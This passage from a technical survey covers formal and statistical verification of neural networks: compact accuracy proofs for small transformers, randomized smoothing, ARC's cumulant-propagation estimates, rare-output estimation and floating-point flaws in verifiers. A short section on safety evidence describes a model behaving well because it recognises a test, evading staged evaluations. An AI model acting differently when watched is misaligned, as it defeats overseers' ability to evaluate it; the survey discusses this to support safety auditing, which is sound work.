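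If the number of inputs is finite, such a proof can always be constructed by running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it may take far too long. The bound "at least 0%" needs no computation but is useless. A compact proof lies between these extremes, taking much less computation than running every input but giving a bound somewhat below the true accuracy.

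Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any network of the given architecture. Since the argument is short and covers all such networks, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The bound is valid even if the explanation of the network is mistaken, though it may be low. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

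### Finding the largest of K numbers

The test task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on it with K = 4. Each has one attention layer with a single head, no ReLUs, and 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies this by 64.

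The scores that such a network gives to the 64 possible answers depend on three parts:

- The attention part determines how much weight each number in the sequence receives.
- The output part determines how a number that receives attention changes the scores.
- The direct path adds the effect of the last number in the sequence, bypassing attention.

The researchers studied one network closely and then checked their findings on all 151. Attention increases with the size of the number and hardly depends on its position or on the last number in the sequence. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so in the sequence (49, 50, 49, 49) the 50 still gets about 53% of the total. The output part then copies the number that received the most attention. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only if the whole sequence consists of such numbers,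 which happens in about 0.01% of cases. The direct path has little effect.

### From brute force to the most compressed proof

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to varying degrees. The table shows six of them for K = 4, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks. In the complexity formulas, v is the number of possible values (64) and d is the width of the network (32).

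| Proof | Growth of the cost | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²K² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | v²K² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | v²K² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Both simplified as far as possible | v²K² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

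The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. In the sequence (12, 50, 7, 30), the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the network answers correctly when the other two numbers are both 12, and also when they are both 7, then it should answer correctly when one is 12 and the other is 7. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this for one-layer transformers that have only attention. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst order rather than trying them all. That leaves at most about v³K cases, and the proof needs roughly four million times fewer operations than brute force. On average, it still leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unproved, although the networks answer nearly all of them correctly.

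The sub-cubic proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by grouping together all the numbers that are smaller than the largest by at least a chosen gap. For the whole group, it assumes the worst effect on attention and the worst effect on the scores, even if different numbers cause them. Sequences with a number inside the gap count as errors.

Bounding effects separately can give a much weaker bound than bounding them together. Suppose a sum has two terms that depend on a number y. The first is 0 or 10, the second is 0 or −10, and they always cancel. The true minimum is 0, but adding the separate minima gives −10. Moving the part of the first term that depends on y into the second term before taking minima gives the correct answer of 0. Gross and colleagues call this step the "mean+diff trick", and it raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

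The last three proofs simplify the attention part, the direct path or both. For a network of this size, they save hardly any operations in total, because every proof still multiplies out the matrices of the output part, which takes v²d operations. The researchers found no way to shorten that step. The saving would matter more in a network with a larger vocabulary.

The advantage over brute force is much clearer for longer sequences.

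| K | Possible sequences | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof | Proved accuracy, cubic | Proved accuracy, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For K = 20, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof finishes in under two minutes.

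### Why the bounds loosen

The simplified proofs replace a matrix with a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Such a matrix takes little memory to store and little compute to multiply. The proof then has to bound the effect of the residue, the difference between the original matrix and its replacement.

A product AB shows the problem. Let A and B each be a matrix of ones plus a residue whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose a row of A is (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and a column of B is (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9). Their product is

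1.21 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 4,

exactly what the ones alone would give, because the residues cancel. A proof that uses only the size of the residues has to allow every entry to be 0.9 or every entry to be 1.1, so it can only place the product between 3.24 and 4.84.

A better proof exactly computes the product of each residue with the other matrix's ones, which takes little work. The only part left to bound is the product of the two residues, a sum of four terms that are each at most 0.01 in size, so the range narrows to between 3.96 and 4.04. Narrowing it further would require multiplying the residues, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid.

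The gap widens with the size and number of the matrices. If each entry in a product of residues is a sum of n terms whose signs behave like coin flips, the sum typically grows as √n, but the worst case grows as n. Each further multiplication widens the gap by another factor of √n. For a product of four matrices with n = 32, the worst case is about 180 times the typical size.

The attention part of the Max-of-4 network is a product of four such matrices. Its simplified form is very accurate because the largest rank-one component is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest components from all four matrices in the network they studied most closely, then measured how much the residue could vary within a row of the attention table.

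| Method | Largest variation within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four residues | 1.85 |
| Best bound that multiplies out some of them | 5.7 |
| Bound from the largest stretching factor of each matrix | 43 |
| Bound from one pass through the entries of each matrix | 97 |
| Bound from the sum of squared entries of each matrix | 2,732 |

In the same units, attention rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the true residue is too small to change which number gets the most attention. With a bound of 97, however, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to a number 13 below the largest. For this network, loosening the bound from 5.7 to 97 lowered the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%. The proof is just as sensitive to the bound on the direct path's residue. Averaged over all the networks, a cruder bound there lowered the proved accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%.

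### Modular addition

The Max-of-K networks contain no ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLUs that adds two numbers modulo 59. Attention in this network is constant, so the ReLU layer is the only nonlinear part.

They found that the layer approximates an integral. The neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency k. Within a group, every neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the total area is close to

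⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs and c is a possible answer. This is largest when c is the correct sum.

The proof bounds the difference between the rectangles and the integral. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where they meet. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons and gives one bound that holds for all a, b and c.

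For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved bound on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. Any bound below 100% is informative, but these are 11 to 16 times the true error. Errors above and below the curve partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to compute that cancellation efficiently. Their bound covers only the error in approximating the integral, not how often the network answers correctly.

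### Group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) did prove accuracy for networks with ReLUs. The networks have one hidden layer, take two rearrangements of five objects, and must output their combination. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. As with a compressed network, a correct answer carries over to the real network if the difference between the two networks' scores is too small to cancel that answer's lead. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs for which this holds.

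Finding the lead takes a single run of the idealised network, because its symmetry makes the lead the same for every input. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The difference would grow with the number of rearrangements, since the computation needed grows with the cube of that number for brute force but only with its square for the proof.

The bound was at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks and 0% for about half. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks deviated from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

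Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which describes the groups of inputs to which each neuron responds alike. The proofs they built from it guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. They accept that the explanation describes individual neurons correctly, but it leaves so much about the weights open that every answer could be wrong in the worst case. They add that the way they turned it into a proof may have weakened the guarantee more than necessary.

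### Attempts on larger models

Researchers had to devise these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations in all of a model's layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the error of this description from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ Kₗ × (error before it) + new error in layer l.

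Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. With a factor of 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and over 100 after ten.

The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method gave informative bounds within single ReLU-type layers, but none for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The total error remained too large for a useful proof. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a similar formula to combine certificates for separate transformer blocks. The errors simply add up if no block magnifies differences, but otherwise they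 grow in the same way.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves a narrower result about the language model GPT-2. Interpretability researchers often explain a layer using a substitute network with more readable features. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to bound the difference between the substitute's output and the original layer's for inputs near a given sentence. The differences were large in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one substitute with verification in mind reduced the proved difference by about 90%. However, verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the full model, so each layer's proof starts from a set constructed for that layer alone, and the proofs do not combine into a guarantee about GPT-2's answers.

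So far, then, the useful accuracy bounds for whole networks come from one-layer networks trained on small mathematical tasks.

### What a loose bound means

Gross and colleagues present compact proofs mainly as a way to measure how well someone understands a network. A good explanation should allow a proof that is short, tight or both. Among proofs of the same type, bounds were tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified form. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, and consider compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. The best evidence that compact proofs can measure understanding comes from the group-operation proofs, which Jaburi also worked on. The researchers there followed up on low bounds and found networks that their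 explanation did not fit.

Better interpretability would tighten a loose bound if the looseness came from something nobody has understood yet, but the residues may contain nothing further to understand. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation of why errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. If so, interpretability could not remove the worst-case allowance for these errors, and that allowance would grow with depth.

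The existing experiments can't settle this, because a low bound could result from a wrong explanation, a poorly constructed proof or a residue without structure. The Max-of-K residue is the clearest case for the pessimistic view, because it is harmless and the researchers know its exact size, yet they found no short proof that it is harmless.

Gross and colleagues call these accumulating errors a key challenge and leave open whether the approach can scale to larger models. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing that idea and describes it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

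## Using statistical certificates and estimates when proof is too costly

A worst-case proof has to allow for small errors all adding up, even if they nearly cancel in practice. Someone who has to judge a large network may therefore need to accept a statistical certificate, or even an estimate with no guarantee.

### Random testing

As with the simulated aircraft encounters, if a network passes all N independent tests drawn from a distribution D, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under D is at most about 3/N. For a million tests without a failure, that limit is about 3 in a million. At 99.9% confidence, it rises to about 6.9 in a million.

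The formula does not depend on the number of parameters or inputs. It holds for any network, even one built by an adversary, as long as the adversary could not predict the tests.

Frequent failures are easy to measure. In the two-input ReLU network, 31.25% of the input square violates the property y ≤ 1, and a sample of 10,000 random points would give this rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, 95% of the time. Rare failures take far more tests, because measuring a rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p tests, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

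The limit applies only to situations drawn from D. If users meet some situations up to 100 times as often as D produces them, the limit rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If they meet situations that D never produces, there is no limit. Even if the limit of 3 in a million holds, a system that handles a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day.

### Probability bounds that hold with certainty

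Branch and bound can remove the risk of an unlucky sample. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) split the input box much as Marzari and colleagues' exact counter does, but they run bound propagation on the pieces and stop as soon as the bounds on the probability of a violation are tight enough to give an answer.

Bounding the violation rate takes less work than counting violations exactly. For the property y ≤ 1, a few cuts placed the rate between 25% and 37.5%. If the requirement is a rate of at most 40%, the verifier can stop. The method also works when inputs are not uniformly distributed, and it can compare probabilities. For example, it can prove that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as advantaged ones.

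In a robustness study of the ACAS Xu networks, the method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. But these networks have only five inputs, and each additional input can multiply the number of pieces. To find the method's limits, Boetius and colleagues used income data to build MiniACSIncome, a harder benchmark in which the number of inputs increases step by step.

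### Randomized smoothing

An average failure rate is little help against an adversary who chooses the input. Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it certifies every input within some distance of a given one. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines g(x) as the class that f is most likely to return for x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

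The certificate for an input x takes three steps:

1. Make N noisy copies of x and run f on each of them.
2. Count the votes. From the counts, calculate a lower confidence limit p₀ for the share of the leading class and an upper limit p₁ for the runner-up.
3. Calculate the radius r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)).

*Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, gives the radius formula. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard Gaussian falls below 1.28 in 90% of draws. With σ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. If the confidence limits are right, g returns the same class for every input within a Euclidean distance of 0.64 from x.

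The formula comes from the worst possible f. Moving x moves all its noisy copies with it. Among classifiers that give 90% of the votes to the leading class, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at a distance of 1.28σ from x. Moving x 1.28σ straight toward that boundary ties the vote, and no other classifier with the same initial vote can reach a tie over a shorter distance. The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so it works for a network of any size.

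The certificate covers g, not f, so a developer who uses it must collect votes for every prediction in deployment. The network f must also classify noisy inputs well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results in which the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes over all coordinates. At a radius of 0.5, an earlier method with uniform noise certified 69.8% of images if the network had trained on noisy images. Without such training, it certified 10.2%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. At a radius of 3, the trained network's figure fell to 29.2%.

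Smoothing scales to ImageNet, a standard test set for large classifiers, with photographs in 1,000 classes. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. At 10,000 runs per image, certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set takes 500 million runs. If the vote is unanimous and the confidence is 99.9%, the largest possible radius grows slowly with the number of votes, from 2.46σ with 1,000 votes to 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000.

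The Laplace-bridged method reduces computation by treating the network as linear near the input x and calculating how the noise passes through it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it certified more images than standard smoothing and was almost ten times as fast.

*LipNeXt* also puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%, and calls even this too high where security is critical. Lowering the rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only about twice as many votes for the same radius. The use of Euclidean distance is a more lasting limitation. An image for the VGG16 classifier consists of 150,528 numbers, so changing each by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of 388ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 therefore covers changing every number by only 0.66/255, while local robustness queries typically allow 1/255 or more.

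### Cumulant propagation

Sampling and smoothing treat the network as a black box, whereas ARC wants to calculate average behaviour from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents such a method for fully connected networks with random weights. Given the weights of a particular network, the method estimates the network's average output over standard Gaussian inputs without running it on any input.

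The method describes each layer's values by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the covariances. The third-order cumulant of a single value X is the average of (X − mean)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian, all cumulants of order three and above are zero. In a layer with n neurons, the cumulants of order k form a tensor with k indices, each running from 1 to n.

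The calculation goes through the network once:

1. Start with the input, which has mean 0, the identity matrix as its covariance and no higher cumulants.
2. At a weight matrix W, contract every index of every cumulant tensor with W. The mean μ becomes Wμ, the covariance Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and the third-order entry for neurons i, j and k becomes Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₖ꜀ κₐᵦ꜀, summed over a, b and c (written β and c as subscripts).
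3. At an activation function, write the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, cut the series off, and calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
4. After the last layer, read off the mean of the output.

Step 2 introduces no error of its own, while step 3 is an approximation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between exact "deduction" and a "projection" that simplifies the result to keep its complexity manageable.

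A single neuron shows what happens at an activation. If its input h is a standard Gaussian, the mean of ReLU(h) is

∫₀^∞ h e^(−h²/2)/√(2π) dh = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

The mean of its square is ½, so the variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.34.

If the two-input network has standard Gaussian inputs, its hidden values h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ are Gaussians with variance 2 and covariance 0. Each ReLU output has mean √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.564, so the mean of y is 1.128. This calculation is exact, as it always is with one hidden layer.

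The calculation becomes approximate when another neuron computes ReLU(y − 1), because y is not Gaussian. It is never negative and is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. Treating y as a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.533 for the new neuron's mean, while the true value is 0.526. Including the third cumulant of y gives 0.523, which roughly halves the error.

### Hermite series and repeated neurons

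The first Hermite polynomials are 1, h, h² − 1 and h³ − 3h. If h is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different ones averages zero, which makes them convenient for calculating means and covariances. The series for ReLU begins

ReLU(h) = 0.399 + 0.5h + 0.199(h² − 1) + …

If two neurons have standard Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ, the series gives the covariance of their outputs as

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

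In a random network of width 256, the correlation ρ between two different neurons is typically about 1/16 in size. The first term of the series is then 0.0156 and the others add about 0.0003 in total, so dropping them causes little error. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and in that case the first term gives a variance of 0.25, while the true value is 0.34. Widening the network does not reduce this error.

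Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances directly, and similarly treat higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. If the highest order is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order. Without these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the width grew, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### What factorised storage saves

In a random network of large width n, each neuron adds up many weakly dependent values, so its input is close to Gaussian and the higher cumulants are small. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ for a fixed depth. Tracking one more order therefore divides the squared error by about n and multiplies the computation by about n. Taking n times as many samples also divides the squared error by n, for n times the computation. The basic version of the method is guaranteed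 only to match sampling, up to a constant factor.

The advantage comes from storing the higher cumulants in factorised form. At width 256, the third-order tensor has 16.8 million entries, and contracting it with a weight matrix takes on the order of n⁴ multiplications. If a layer's neurons were independent, though, its only nonzero third-order cumulants would be one number κₐ per neuron. After the weight matrix W, the tensor would be

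Σₐ κₐ Wᵢₐ Wⱼₐ Wₖₐ.

The n numbers κₐ and the matrix W describe it completely. Multiplying by a further matrix V would only replace W with VW, which takes n³ multiplications. Real neurons are not independent, but Wu and colleagues found a factorised form with on the order of n² numbers that every step of the algorithm preserves, and using it leaves the estimate unchanged.

By their operation counts, this reduces the third-order method from about 57 billion to 11 billion operations for four hidden layers of width 256, and by a factor of about 17 at width 1,024. However, the factorised method's operation count grows with the square of the depth, so the full tensor takes fewer operations in a deep, narrow network.

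The resulting theorem is that, for a network of width n and fixed depth, the method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs n²/ε², so the method is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². Its proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the gain was about 1,000-fold. With eight layers, the fourth-order method did worse than sampling. Networks with GELU and tanh activations gave similar results.

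These figures count arithmetic operations. But in actual running time, the method often does worse than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the program, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges.

The advantage is larger for rare events. In a separate test, the last activation output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output was a small probability. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is less accurate than always estimating zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method still had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. It was more accurate than all the alternatives down to about 2 in 100 million, and below that no method did much better than an estimate of zero.

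Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. Related methods have the same problem. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reports that propagating means and covariances through Bayesian networks, whose weights are random variables, badly distorts predictions after five layers.

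ARC turned the problem into a public contest with a $100,000 prize pool. Its first full phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey from August 2026, reports that the third-order method's gain over sampling fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. The best published entries used improved forms of sampling, but the top-ranked entrants published nothing, so the survey does not show which method worked best.

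The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, which should suit cumulant methods much better.

### Why trained networks are different

The theorem bounds an average over random weights. It promises nothing for one particular network, and training selects weights that are anything but random.

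The binary neuron with three inputs fires when at least two of them are +1, which happens half the time if the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Now suppose an earlier layer sets x₃ = x₁x₂. Each input still has mean 0 and each pair still has covariance 0, but the only possible inputs are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1), so the neuron fires a quarter of the time. A method that tracks only means and covariances gives the same estimate for both cases. Tracking third-order statistics would reveal this dependence, but whatever order a method tracks up to, a similar construction with more inputs can create a dependence that appears only at a higher order.

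Such strong dependences are very unlikely in random networks, but training can create them if they lower the loss. ARC therefore expects that a method for trained networks will need "advice", which is extra information about which higher-order deviations to track. A program would update this advice at every training step.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. Instead, the advice supplies tensors of Hermite coefficients for the whole function, and the cumulants are sums over many contractions of these tensors. Brute force can approximate these sums if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. ARC was still looking for an efficient way to approximate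 them at less extreme widths.

No published method extends cumulant propagation to ordinary trained networks with a comparable guarantee. ARC calls the problem challenging even for tiny models, and its *AlgZoo* describes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack an explanation.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

Other methods do work on trained networks, but without such a theorem. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set small transformers the task of estimating how often a given word piece, or token, comes out as the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same task for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. There are three main approaches:

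- **Importance sampling** draws suspicious inputs more often and corrects for it. If a trigger normally occurs once in a million inputs and the program includes it in half of its draws, each hit counts as only two millionths. If the search finds no trigger, the estimate is zero.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition** runs n ordinary inputs, splits each internal activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 10,000 runs, it gets 100 million combinations. It assumes that the parts are independent, and tends to overestimate rare events because they are not.
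- **Multilevel splitting** breaks a rare event into stages. If one in ten points passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. After each stage, the program copies the survivors and moves the copies at random before raising the bar.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied multilevel splitting to the inputs of a network. Parulekar and Liu apply the method to a language model's internal activations, which are easier to vary in small steps than text. Their program samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit leads to a wrong estimate.

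Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from activations, and that both did better than plain sampling. Part of the evaluation adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, and Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has these in practice. In their own comparison, if overestimates and underestimates count about equally, multilevel splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. If underestimates count for much more, quadratic logit decomposition can come out ahead because it errs on the high side, which a safety auditor may well prefer.

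### Unproved estimates as safety evidence

The argument for accepting estimates is strongest where testing fails. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

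In the same example, if one hidden trigger causes all three conditions, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Measuring each condition separately would give the same results whether the conditions were independent or shared a trigger. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for independence, which nobody has proved.

Another argument for estimates is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. ARC doubts that a highly intelligent system would fall for staged temptations, so running it on many inputs may reveal little. An estimate calculated from the weights does not require fooling the model, but it does require a formal description of the inputs and of the harmful output. Such a description is easy to write for Gaussian inputs but hard to write for the requests that people send to a language model.

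Wu and colleagues also propose training networks on such estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster, in which case it does nothing to discourage it. An estimate could still assign the disaster a probability, which training could then lower. In their one demonstration, a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16, slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this is because the estimate has a consistent bias, whereas sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel. The bias also matters for safety, because training could lower the estimate by exploiting the bias instead of removing the danger.

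Cumulant propagation differs from a sampling certificate mainly in its source of randomness. The 3/N limit relies on the tester's own random draws, so it holds for any fixed network, however its developer produced it. The theorem on cumulant propagation relies on random weights, and training breaks that assumption. ARC hopes instead for a guarantee that holds on average over the randomness of training, using advice that a program compiles alongside the training run. ARC thinks this advice need not be verifiable. That may be acceptable for a developer who controls the training run, but an outside auditor who receives only the weights and the advice would have to trust the advice.

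In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the wider plan of detecting misalignment through such explanations "an ambitious bet". For now, estimates are more useful for flagging a possible danger than for ruling one out. An auditor can use a high estimate to decide where to search, and if the search finds a harmful input, anyone can confirm it by running the network. A low estimate has no such check, because confirming a probability of 10⁻⁹ by sampling would take billions of runs.

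## Checking that a verifier's answer is correct

Running the network on a counterexample can confirm it, but running the network can't confirm a proof, so anyone who relies on the answer "proved" has to trust the verifier. That answer can be false because the verifier has a bug, or because the deployed network computes slightly different numbers from the one the verifier analysed. It can also be true but useless if the property does not express what its author meant.

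### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. In double precision, the whole numbers just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. The order of the additions then changes the result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

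The result also depends on the number of digits stored. In single precision the same rounding error occurs at 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A property proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs on a machine that rounds. In exact arithmetic, the output y of the two-input ReLU network never exceeds 2. On a machine that keeps two significant digits and rounds halves up, the input (1, 0.051) gives h₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.95. Their sum is 2.05, which the machine rounds to 2.1. The claim y ≤ 2.5 still holds at this input because its margin is larger than the rounding error.

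Actual rounding errors are usually far smaller, but a margin is not always enough. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a deployed network can be designed to differ arbitrarily from its real-number version. One of the paper's digit classifiers got 98.11% of test images right at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All ten verifier set-ups tested, including three of β-CROWN, certified images for such networks without detecting the difference.

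Two earlier studies had found related problems. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that a verified network can misbehave if it runs at a different precision from the verifier's. In the same year, Zombori and colleagues caused some verifiers to give wrong answers by exploiting rounding errors in their optimisation solvers.

More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not close this gap, because it only gives a better proof about the real-number network. Interval bounds with outward rounding do cover the deployed network's result if they are computed with the same order of additions, precision and rounding rule as that network. But the order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once, and it can change from run to run on parallel processors. To cover every possible order, the verifier would have to find the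 one that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. They knew of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary.

### How competitions settle disagreements

If one tool in VNN-COMP reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. Before 2026 they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. With a tolerance of 0.0001, for example, one tool could prove y ≤ 2 for the two-input network while another submitted the input (1, 0) as a counterexample, even though y is exactly 2 there.

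Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet its conditions exactly, according to Ladner and colleagues. The competition organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If that output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample refutes every claimed proof. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools' proofs are not refuted. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the result in borderline cases still depends on the software.

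Eight of the 13 tools that competed in 2026 gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such cases, and its developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one each. Vibecheck, the tool written with Claude Code, had none.

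SobolBox's errors come from its method rather than from a bug. It samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the results file records them the same way as proofs.

These counts are a lower limit, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every query on the vision transformer benchmark, and no participant could refute any of them. The organisers later traced the results to a problem with an external solver.

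One way to check a verifier is to test it on queries with known answers. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, into networks, so the organisers know every correct answer in advance.

### Hidden counterexamples

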